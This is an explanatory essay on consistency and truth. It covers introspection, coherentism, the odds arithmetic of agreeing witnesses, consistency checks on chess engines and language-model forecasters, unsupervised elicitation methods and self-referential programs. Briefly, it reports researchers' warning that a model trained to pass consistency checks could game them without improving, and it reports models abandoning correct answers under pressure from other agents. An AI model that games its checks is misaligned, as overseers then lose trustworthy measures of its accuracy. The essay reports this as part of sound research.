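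Schwitzgebel acknowledges that the card measures what people can make out, not what their experience is like. The brain might fill in the rest so that the whole desk really does look sharp. He also discusses emotions. When his wife says he seems angry about doing the dishes, he examines his feelings and finds no anger, but he thinks she is usually right. He grants that some introspective judgements are hard to get wrong, such as that a bright red object in good light looks red, but adds that it is just as hard to be wrong about the chair one is sitting on.

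Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts for the sake of argument that people often misjudge their experience, but still sees an important difference between introspection and perception. In perception, a perfect illusion can justify a false belief about the world. Suppose instead that someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that your neck feels hot. Smithies holds that the cold feeling itself justifies the belief that your neck feels cold, and that you have failed to use that justification. If Smithies is right, everyone who has an experience is entitled to believe that she has it. But someone who has mistaken cold for heat has no signal that she has used the wrong evidence.

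A few beliefs about one's own mind can't be false. For example, "I am thinking" is true whenever someone thinks it. Schwitzgebel considers such cases banal, and they don't help people find out much else. Maria can be certain that she is thinking about the museum without learning anything about its opening hours.

### Seeing mathematical truths

Nobody can check whether an axiom is true with a physical test. Gödel suggested in 1964 that mathematicians have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". He saw no reason to trust this perception less than sense perception. But he didn't think intuition had to give immediate knowledge of mathematical objects, any more than the senses do of physical ones, and he thought mathematicians could also judge an axiom by its consequences.

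Gödel had earlier been much less confident. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) quotes a 1933 lecture in which he said that the axioms of set theory presuppose a kind of Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. He said this view "cannot satisfy any critical mind" and doesn't even produce the conviction that the axioms are consistent.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose claims that mathematicians can see that certain mathematical statements are true, and combines this with Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind isn't a computer. In *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, the computer scientist Doyle (1990) replies that he also experiences seeing mathematical objects spread out before him like a landscape, but that this vision is limited. Most mathematical truths are so long that nobody could write them down on paper the size of the universe,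 even with characters the size of protons. Computers can't determine all mathematical truths either, so seeing some of them doesn't set people apart from computers.

Penrose cites mathematicians' agreement about proofs they understand as evidence that they share an unchanging grasp of truth. Doyle answers that their understanding could still change as they learn. Similarly, English speakers of any period largely agree about what counts as meat, but the word once meant food of any kind. Mathematicians don't always agree, either. A minority called intuitionists reject the principle that every statement is either true or false, and with it some proofs that most mathematicians accept. Doyle's reply shows that agreement is weak evidence that mathematicians see the truth, but not that their mathematical vision is an illusion, since they could still see the truth imperfectly.

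In 1893, the German logician Gottlob Frege published a system for deriving arithmetic from logic alone. One of its axioms, *Basic Law V*, is the best-known example of an axiom that seemed true but wasn't. Under this law, two concepts have the same "extension" (roughly, the collection of things that fall under a concept) exactly when the same things fall under both. For example, if the museums in town that close on Mondays are exactly the ones with a café, then "museum in town that closes on Mondays" and "museum in town with a café" have the same extension.

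In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that Frege's logical system was inconsistent. The contradiction is a version of the paradox of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Let R be the concept "is the extension of a concept that it doesn't fall under", and let r be the extension of R. Then r falls under R if and only if it doesn't.

- Suppose it does. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r doesn't fall under. F and R have the same extension, so by Basic Law V the same things fall under both. Therefore r doesn't fall under R after all.
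- Suppose it doesn't. Then r is the extension of a concept that it doesn't fall under, namely R. But that is exactly what it takes to fall under R, so it does.

Frege wrote in 1893 that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over Basic Law V, and he later admitted that this law had never seemed as obvious to him as the others. Someone who trusts intuition could argue that his intuition had therefore given him reason to doubt it. Yet he considered it a law of logic and built arithmetic on it. If intuition comes in degrees of clarity, mathematicians must still judge how much clarity is enough, and Frege misjudged it. Russell later found the mistake by deriving a contradiction, not by inspecting the axiom more closely.

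Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1973. Maria's belief that the door is open depends on the door, because light from it reaches her eyes. Numbers reflect no light, and if they exist outside space and time and have no effect on anything, it is hard to see how anybody's beliefs could depend on them. Gödel's comparison doesn't help, because it leaves out the link between the mind and the objects that makes perception work.

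Benacerraf assumed that knowing about something requires a causal connection with it, an assumption many philosophers now reject. Hartry Field restated the problem without it. Platonists think that mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, so they should be able to explain why those beliefs match the facts. Similarly, it would be strange if millions of beliefs about a distant village were correct even though nobody had ever had contact with it.

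One Platonist answer to Benacerraf's problem, from Mark Balaguer, is that every consistent mathematical theory correctly describes some mathematical objects. Mathematicians would then need only a consistent theory, not contact with the objects or mathematical vision, to have true beliefs about them. But consistent theories that contradict each other would all be true, each of different objects. Philosophers who deny that mathematical objects exist avoid the problem, but on their view mathematicians have no such objects to see. According to Feferman, Platonism about sets has few supporters among philosophers of mathematics, although Penrose writes as if it were generally accepted.

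### Checking beliefs against other beliefs

Direct access also faces a general objection. Suppose Maria believes that the museum is open because of a sign on the door. She trusts the sign because a friend who works there told her that the staff keep it up to date. If every belief needs support from another, her reasons must go on for ever, return to a belief she has already used, or stop at one that has no support. Philosophers call this the *regress of justification*, and ancient sceptics argued that none of the three outcomes justifies anything.

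Donald Davidson argued in 1983 that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. When Maria pulls the door and feels it move, the sensation causes her to believe that the door is open. But on his view the sensation can't justify her belief, because it isn't a claim that could support the belief or conflict with it. She also can't set aside all her beliefs to compare them with the world.

*Foundationalists* reply that the chain of reasons stops at "basic" beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs. In the classical version, these are beliefs about appearances, such as "it looks to me as if the door is open". It is then hard to justify inferring that the door really is open. Richard Fumerton compares such inferences to fortune-telling. A tarot reading can't justify the belief that someone will die soon unless we have some justification for thinking that tarot cards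 predict the future. Similarly, Maria would need a reason to think that appearances are a good guide to whether doors are open, and her evidence for that comes from other appearances.

Other foundationalists think that seeing the open door can justify Maria's belief directly, unless she has a reason to doubt it. Critics ask how an experience can do this. If it represents the door as open, it could be wrong, so it seems to need support too. If it doesn't represent anything, it is unclear how it could support a belief about the door. A reasonable answer is that only beliefs need justification. We can ask Maria to justify her belief that the door is open, but it makes no sense to ask her to justify how the door looks to her. Reliabilists answer instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the person can show this.

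These replies make it plausible that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, so Davidson's claim about reasons may be too strong. But they don't help Maria much once she doubts a particular belief. If she wonders whether she really saw the door open, she can go back, push it again or ask the guard. Each check gives her another belief to compare with the first. She can form a belief through a reliable process without knowing that the process is reliable, and a direct realist who sees a churchyard can't tell by introspection that she isn't hallucinating it.

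If beliefs can be checked only against other beliefs, consistency is one of the few tests a reasoner can run alone. Maria can't tell from home whether the Maritime Museum will be open on Monday, but she can discover that her three statements about it can't all be true. In the same way, Russell could refute Frege's system without settling whether anyone perceives sets. Maria can also redo a calculation or ask whether her beliefs explain one another, but these tests also compare beliefs with other beliefs.

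Trying the door also gives her a belief, but unlike at home, the door helps determine what she believes, and the result may contradict everything she expected. If she looked only at her old guidebook, her beliefs could stay consistent for years and never improve.

Even the test she runs at home requires her to remember what she said and notice the conflict, and she can get either wrong. Johnson-Laird's puzzles showed that people make predictable mistakes about which statements can be true together.

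## Does consistency show that beliefs are true?

At least one of Maria's contradictory beliefs about the museum had to be false, but the consistent beliefs from her old guidebook were all false. People still often treat agreement as a sign of truth. A detective takes a story more seriously when its details fit together, and most of us believe news more readily once a second person tells us the same thing. Whether it makes sense to treat agreement this way depends on where the details came from.

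### Stories that hang together

According to the *coherence theory of justification*, a person is justified in holding a belief if it fits well with the rest of what she believes. It is one answer to the regress of justification, because it doesn't need basic beliefs to support all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the version that Laurence BonJour published in 1985. On his view, beliefs must be logically consistent to be coherent, and they are more coherent the more they support one another. They are less coherent if they fall into unconnected groups or include unexplained anomalies.

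For example, suppose that John was near a bank during a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he deposited a large sum of money the next day. None of these claims follows from the other two, but each is more likely if the others are true. The claims that John owns a gun, that Paris is in France and that whales are mammals are consistent too, but they don't support each other.

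A good detective novel can be more coherent than most people's memories of last week, even though its events are invented. The philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that a novel's coherence gives us no reason at all to believe it. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so critics ask how it could connect them to the world. They also point out that equally coherent stories can contradict each other, as when two novels describe the same murder but name different killers.

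BonJour tried to avoid this problem by giving a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, such as Maria's belief that the door is open when she looks at it. Maria can't choose what she will see, whereas a novelist can invent whatever fits the plot. Lewis thought that such beliefs must be somewhat credible before coherence can add anything, but BonJour disagreed. Both argued from the example of independent witnesses who tell the same story.

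### When witnesses agree

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. Suppose a witness names the culprit with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If she names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 60%. In 1,000 such crimes, Smith would be guilty of 100, and she would name him in 60 of those. In the 900 he didn't commit, she would name an innocent suspect 360 times, and 40 of those times it would be Smith. She would therefore name him 100 times and be right 60 times.

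Suppose a second, equally reliable witness names Smith without having spoken to the first. This witness would name him in 36 of the 60 crimes he committed but in fewer than two of the 40 he didn't, so the probability that he is guilty rises to about 95%. It would not rise at all if the second witness had only repeated what the first one said.

| Reports | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
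| None | 10% |
| One witness names Smith | 60% |
| Two independent witnesses name Smith | 95% |
| One names Smith and the other copies her | 60% |
| Both guess at random and happen to name Smith | 10% |

Two people name Smith in each of the last three rows. Their statements fit together equally well in all three rows, but the probability that the statements are true ranges from 10% to 95%.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Smith's odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by

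P(witness names Smith if he is guilty) ÷ P(witness names Smith if he is innocent).

For the reliable witness, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.044, or 13.5. One report makes the odds 13.5 to 9, and two make them about 182 to 9. For someone who guesses, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, so the odds stay the same even if twenty guessers name Smith.

BonJour claimed that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show they were telling the truth, even if we knew them to be habitual liars. But suppose twenty witnesses are only guessing, and all of them name Smith. This is equally unlikely whether he is guilty or innocent, so their agreement is not evidence either way. If the witnesses are habitual liars, their agreement makes his guilt less likely. When two witnesses who each name the culprit only 5% of the time both name Smith, the probability that he is guilty falls to about 2%.

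Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that agreement can't help if the individual reports are worthless, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Huemer has since questioned the proof's definitions of independence and of a worthless report. However, Lewis's condition is easy to meet. A witness who names the culprit 20% of the time is only slightly better than a guesser, yet if five such witnesses independently name Smith, the probability that he did it rises to about 86%.

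Roche defends coherentism by asking what we should assume about a witness we know nothing about. If there are ten suspects and she is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always lies, she names the culprit half the time. If two such witnesses both name Smith, Smith is 90% likely to be guilty. For a witness to do no better than a random guess, she must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, and Roche thinks it is unreasonable to expect coherence to lead to the truth in such bad conditions. This is a fair point, but assuming even odds of honesty already makes a single report 50% likely to be true. Agreement then strengthens credibility the reports already had, as Lewis said it would.

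### More coherent but less likely

Credible, independent witnesses can make a story more likely by agreeing, but Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the more coherent of two stories isn't always the more likely one, even when the witnesses are equally good. In a simplified version of their argument, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they are less likely to be all true, because Rick's claim could be false even if the other two are true.

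Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this leaves out some of the evidence. Rick's report also gives us a reason to believe Jane and Carl, so once we take into account who said what, all three claims together can be more likely than the first two were before Rick spoke.

Philosophers have proposed many measures of coherence that use only the probabilities of the statements. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, for example, divides the probability that all the statements are true by what that probability would be if they were independent. If two witnesses name the same one of ten equally likely suspects, the measure is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. With only two suspects, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 2, because agreement is less striking.

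In 2005 Olsson proved that a measure that distinguishes between such cases can't always give the higher score to the reports that are more likely to be true. To see why, suppose that each witness either knows who did it or guesses at random among all the suspects. If two witnesses name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is as follows:

| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
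|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% | 33% |

Shogenji's measure gives the case with ten suspects the higher score regardless of how often the witnesses know who did it. That ranking is wrong when they rarely know, but reversing it would be wrong when they often know.

This comparison may seem unfair because each suspect's probability of guilt starts at 50% in one case and 10% in the other. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a similar result with equal starting probabilities. Suppose a story about the butler and a story about the gardener each contain three details and have a 10% chance of being entirely true. The butler story has a 30% chance of containing exactly one false detail and a 60% chance of containing three. The gardener story has a 20% chance of containing exactly one false detail and a 70% chance of containing two. Three independent witnesses then confirm one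 detail each.

If each witness is ten times as likely to confirm a true detail as a false one, the butler story is now 77% likely to be entirely true and the gardener story 79%. If each witness is only twice as likely to confirm a true detail, the butler story is more likely, at 31% to the gardener story's 27%. The order changes because the butler story is more vulnerable to a single mistake by the witnesses, and the gardener story to two. Reliable witnesses rarely make more than one mistake between them, but unreliable witnesses can easily make two. So whichever story a measure ranks as more coherent, that story will be the less likely one at some level of witness reliability.

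These theorems show that no measure works in every case, but a measure could still work in most. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also more probable. Coherence may therefore be a useful rule of thumb if the sources are credible and independent.

### Turning the chessboard around

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes finding mistakes made by machines that outperform people by looking for contradictions in the machines' answers. For example, if a program gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. People can check this even if the program predicts football much better than they do.

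Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person and scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board by 90 degrees or reflecting it makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. They rotated or reflected 200,000 such positions. The score changed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

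They also compared scores before and after Leela's own recommended move, which should hardly change the evaluation. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because White now had an opportunity for checkmate.

Leela is superhuman despite its occasional contradictions, so they don't show that a program is bad overall. But testing on ordinary positions may make a program look more consistent than it is. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

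Language models did much worse. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. When asked to decide on bail, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to release a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that more consistent models were generally more accurate. They measured inconsistency by how much money someone could be certain to make by betting against the forecasts, as in a Dutch book, and accuracy by the models' errors on questions about events in the summer of 2024. The correlations between inconsistency and error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

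The correlation between consistency and accuracy depended heavily on the kind of consistency. Using the betting measure, consistency with the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100% had a correlation with accuracy of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. If a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance, and the trams a 40% chance of being late if it rains, this rule requires a 20% chance of rain and late trams together. One possible reason for the difference is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the first check but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

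Some of the correlation probably arises because more capable models are both more accurate and more consistent. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The researchers warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to do so without becoming a better forecaster.

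### Searching for answers that fit together

Other researchers have tried to use consistency to find correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a pattern in these numbers that behaves like truth. It gives the model a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. A simple formula converts the internal numbers for each version into a probability that the answer is right. The method adjusts the formula, without using any correct answers, to make the following penalty as small as possible:

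(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The second penalises probabilities near 50%, since otherwise a formula that always gave 50% would have no penalty.

The method averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a formula trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, but the method stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model's internal numbers still contained the right answers when its output was wrong.

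However, the penalty itself does not favour true answers. A formula that gives yes 90% and no 10% has a penalty of 0.01, and so does one that gives yes 10% and no 90%. A formula that gets every answer wrong can therefore do just as well as one that gets every answer right. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that any way of sorting questions into two groups can have a penalty of zero. For example, the formula could give yes 100% for every question with an even number of letters and no 100% for the rest.

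This proof shows only that a useless formula could score best, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens in practice. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each film review that the method was supposed to classify as positive or negative. The method then often detected which word they had added, and its accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. When they instead added a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice on the review, the method detected Alice's opinion. They also cite an analysis in which a standard statistical technique that ignores the penalty worked 97–98% as well, so consistency may have contributed little to the method's original success.

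*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, *internal coherence maximisation*, that requires more than consistency. It labels a set of claims true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others. It also rules out simple contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if the labels fit together better. Requiring each label to be predictable from the others is close to Lewis's definition of coherence, in which each statement must be more likely given all the others.

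A Llama model trained on its own labels judged answers to questions about common misconceptions with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. In another test, five people had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct, while a model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time.

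Most of this success came from making the labels predict each other. On the questions about misconceptions, removing the ban on contradictions made the results only moderately worse. The ban mattered more when the model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, because without it the algorithm almost always gave every claim the same label.

The method can find only patterns that the model already treats as important. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favored poems that mention the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation that fits this failure. Methods of this kind work when the original model already approximates the process that produced the data well.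 As with Lewis's witnesses, coherence among a model's answers helps only if the model is credible to begin with.

A feature other than truth may also be more prominent in a model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to sort political statements by factual correctness, but most of the methods they tested sorted them by political leaning. They didn't test internal coherence maximisation, but they did test a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When they mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

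*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a way to make contrast-consistent search less sensitive to such distractions. Canavan and colleagues tried it, but it didn't change their conclusions. Combining several methods helped only partly. They worry most about uses where nobody can check the answers, because the labels could look perfectly orderly while recording the wrong thing.

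### Thirty identical answers

Researchers often estimate how sure a language model is by asking it the same question many times. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues took 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as several other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

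Thirty matching answers from one model are like thirty matching statements from one witness. They show consistency, but they are much weaker evidence of truth than matching statements from thirty witnesses. Changing an answer to match the other agents' may have been reasonable, since the model had no way to detect that they were wrong. Changed answers are harder to excuse in the tests that used only true statements about something else. For example, if the right answer is Newton, a few facts about Leibniz shouldn't change the model's answer.

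Xu and colleagues also scored each fact by how many related questions a model answered correctly. They compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. When other agents applied pressure, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% for the high-scoring facts, depending on the model, and by 23% to 29% for the low-scoring ones. This supports the idea that beliefs are more secure when they belong to a larger body of knowledge. But calculating the score requires knowing the correct answers to the related questions.

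Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, proposed a measure in August that doesn't require any correct answers. They put a neutral sentence in front of each question and check how much the model's answers change. For example, before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, they mention that many tourists went to an ancient castle. They tested the measure on 16 models by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. The table shows how often a correct answer would score higher than an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than chance:

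| Type of question | Repeating the question | Adding neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 86% | 92% |
| Common sense | 64% | 72% |
| Short factual questions | 79% | 82% |
| High school statistics | 58% | 60% |

The models' own statements of confidence were almost useless, at 49% to 54% across the six tests in the study. Adding neutral sentences worked better than repeating the question, but the improvement was small for factual questions, and neither method was much better than chance for statistics. A neutral sentence is also unlikely to change a wrong answer that a model gives in every context. If a model has learned a popular myth from thousands of web pages, it may repeat the myth whatever comes before the question, even if all those pages copied it from a single source.

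## Why is self-reference easy to build into a machine?

Maria has to think about her own statements, and not only about the museum, to notice that her three statements about it conflict. A machine that checks its own reasoning must also be able to refer to itself. Logicians have good reason to be wary of this ability, since Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system that came from applying a concept to itself. Minsky (1991) argued in *Re: Minds, machines, and Godel*, a post to an online discussion group, that machines should be able to refer to themselves anyway.

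### The price of a ban

According to Minsky, the computation needed for self-reference is "virtually nil". A machine with an input and an output needs only a way to quote, which means treating text as something to examine instead of something to carry out. A spelling checker, for example, can easily check the spelling in its own program. Minsky admits that running an interpreter (a program that carries out other programs) on itself causes a lot of trouble. But a machine that avoided everything close to self-reference couldn't think about Gödel's theorems or reflect on its own thinking. He suspects that such reflection is indispensable for discovery, so he considers it worth the risk of mistakes.

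After Russell discovered his paradox, some logicians tried to ban self-reference by arranging concepts in levels so that nothing could apply to itself. Minsky observes that this ruled out many deductions they still wanted, so they had to invent ways of collapsing the levels again.

Minsky was replying partly to Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who suspected that Minsky regarded inconsistency as a sign of reasoning power. McDermott himself thought it "an unavoidable bug". Minsky quoted this remark and answered that he also thought the bug unavoidable and had never meant that inconsistency was good in itself.

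Minsky's *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980) describes how people live with the bug. Minsky argues that commonsense reasoning is safe only within "islands" of local consistency, and that people gradually learn where the edges are. In his example, a mathematician is told that one more step will lead his proof into a paradox, and replies that he won't take that step. Minsky thinks people cope in the same way, and he compares famous paradoxes to signs that warn skaters about thin ice.

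Minsky offers no evidence that reflection is indispensable, and he concedes that it might not be. His claim about how hard reflection is to build into a machine is much easier to check.

### A program that prints itself

It may seem impossible for a program to print its own text. If it contains an instruction to print some text, it must also print that instruction, which seems to require a further instruction, and so on for ever. This program, from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, does it in two lines of the programming language Python:

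```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for something in quotation marks, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign.

The second line fills the gap in the template with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output is therefore `s =`, followed by the quoted template and then `print(s % s)` on a new line, which is exactly the original program.

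The same trick works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself: Write down these words and then write them again in quotation marks: "Write down these words and then write them again in quotation marks:". The words appear once as a command and once as a quotation, so the instruction doesn't need a third copy.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. It guarantees that for any program that works on the text of a program, such as Minsky's spelling checker, there is another program that does the same job on its own text, without anyone having to supply that text. This second program can still take other input. A program can therefore always obtain its own description and use it in any computation.

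The proof builds a program from three parts that run in order:

1. The first part writes out the text of the other two parts.
2. The second part reads this text and works out what the first part must look like, since the first part does nothing except write it. It then adds the missing text to the front.
3. The third part, the spelling checker, now has the text of the whole program and checks it.

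According to the University of South Carolina's course notes, no program starts out with its own description, so a program that uses one must first compute it.

The theorem also shows why self-reference causes trouble. Suppose a predictor could read any program and always determine correctly whether that program will answer yes to a given question. A programmer could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it, and gives the opposite of the predicted answer. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist.

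### A sentence about its own number

Gödel had used the same idea in 1931 to build a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself. Arithmetic is about numbers, not sentences, so he gave every formula a number, now called its *Gödel number*. For example, if the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 121. The claim that this formula has three symbols then becomes the claim that 121 has three digits, which is a claim about a number.

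Proofs are lists of formulas, so they can have numbers too. Since a machine can check a proof line by line, "this list proves that formula" corresponds to a very complicated relation between two numbers. A system of arithmetic can therefore express claims about what it can prove.

The *diagonal lemma* turns this into self-reference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* explains, the proof relies on the mechanical operation of putting a number into a blank in a formula. Nothing prevents us from putting in the formula's own number. Suppose we want a sentence that says its own Gödel number is even:

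1. Start with a formula in which x is a blank: "Putting x into the blank of formula number x produces a sentence with an even number."
2. This formula has a Gödel number of its own. Suppose it is 5,000, although real Gödel numbers are far larger.
3. Put 5,000 into the blank. The result is the sentence "Putting 5,000 into the blank of formula number 5,000 produces a sentence with an even number."
4. Formula number 5,000 is the formula from step 1, and putting 5,000 into its blank produces the sentence in step 3. That sentence therefore says that its own number is even.

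The formula corresponds to the template in the Python program, and the number 5,000 corresponds to the quotation marks. The construction works for any property the system can express. If the system contains enough arithmetic, it can prove that the new sentence is true exactly when its number has the property.

If we replace "with an even number" by "that has no proof in this system", we get the *Gödel sentence*, which states that the system cannot prove it. Gödel used this sentence to prove his incompleteness theorem. In a draft review of Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*, John McCarthy (1990), who created the programming language Lisp, remarks that a one-line Lisp program can produce the Gödel sentence for a given set of proof rules.

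The Gödel sentence also shows that a ban on self-reference would be hard to enforce. The sentence consists entirely of ordinary arithmetic and contains no phrase like "this sentence" that could be prohibited, so preventing it would mean removing some of the system's arithmetic.

### Reflection in layers

Self-reference doesn't lead to contradictions by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is false but harmless. A sentence such as "This sentence is not true" does lead to a contradiction, because it is true if and only if it is not true.

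A similar paradox arises for machines that reason about their own knowledge. It comes from the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence." If the sentence were false, somebody would know it, and since people can know only what is true, it would be true. So it must be true. But by following this argument, we seem to have come to know the sentence, which would make it false. Richard Montague turned this paradox into a theorem in 1963, showing that a system is inconsistent if it can build such sentences and follows some fairly reasonable rules about knowledge.

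In MIRI's interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander, a logician, describes a way to avoid self-reference. Many AI researchers use *modal logics*, which let them put "the robot knows that" in front of any sentence. The robot can know that the museum is closed, know that it knows this, and so on. Each of these sentences is about a shorter one, so none can be about itself. People seem to manage with only a few layers. Children begin to master knowledge about knowledge at around age four and one further layer at seven or eight, and adults seldom go beyond three or four layers.

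This weakens Minsky's case, because a machine could reflect a good deal without being able to build paradoxical sentences. But the restriction limits what the machine can express. The historian who wrote in her preface that some of her claims were false was talking about her beliefs in general, and Bolander says that expressing such a belief takes a richer logic than the simple modal logic he now uses. Also, a machine that reasons about arithmetic in full will be able to build Gödel sentences whatever logic it uses for knowledge.

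### The chatbot and its files

Self-reference can mean any of four abilities, which people often treat as one. A museum's chatbot refers to itself whenever it writes "I can help you with that." It has a description of itself if its files include a list of the documents it relies on. It uses that description to steer its reasoning if, when a visitor asks about trams, it checks the list, finds nothing about them, and sends the visitor to the tram company. The description is accurate only if the list matches the documents the chatbot uses.

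These abilities can occur separately. The two-line Python program has a complete and correct description of itself but does nothing except print it. The shoppers could refer to themselves and explain why they had chosen a pair of stockings, but their explanations were wrong. A program can obtain every line of its own code, but the predictor example shows that no method can work out from the code what every program will do.

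Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, explains what useful reflection requires beyond a description. Suppose you capsize while canoeing through rapids and swim ashore to work out what went wrong. You need to know what you were doing when the canoe tipped over, and neither a name for yourself nor a general description of yourself gives you that. You also need to be able to change how you paddle afterwards, since even a wonderful theory of a better canoeist is useless if it has no effect on you. Finally, you need to be far enough from the rapids to think about them, but close enough to remember the details.

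Lisp already had plenty of self-reference. Its programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one Lisp program can read and change another. Programmers had also written Lisp interpreters in Lisp. Smith argued that this wasn't enough for a program to reason about itself, because nothing connected the program's description of itself to what it was doing at the time.

### FOL and 3-Lisp

Richard Weyhrauch's early program FOL, which he described in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978), let users converse with it about logic. A user could declare some vocabulary, state that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, and work with the program to conclude that Socrates is mortal. Weyhrauch also wanted machines to be able to discuss their own reasoning. He pointed out that if a computer advised you to sell everything and buy one company's shares, you would want to ask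 it why.

FOL could therefore work with two theories at once, one about a subject such as Socrates and another about proofs in the first theory. *Reflection principles* connected the two. If FOL proved in its theory of proofs that a certain ten-step pattern of argument always works, it could use that result as a new rule and reach the conclusion in one step. FOL could thus use results about its own reasoning to change how it reasoned.

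Smith developed his own system, 3-Lisp, in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). An interpreter runs each 3-Lisp program, another interpreter runs that interpreter, and so on up an infinite tower, which Smith found a way to run on a finite machine. A program can run one of its procedures one level up, as part of its own interpreter. The procedure receives a description of the current values of the program's variables and of what the program still has to do. It can change either, and the program then continues from the new state. For example, a program that keeps returning to the same room while searching for a route through the museum could drop the rest of its plan and start again from the entrance.

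Minsky warned that applying an interpreter to itself would cause trouble, but Smith thought programmers could control it. He compared reflection with recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Recursion also looks viciously circular at first, but programmers use it every day.

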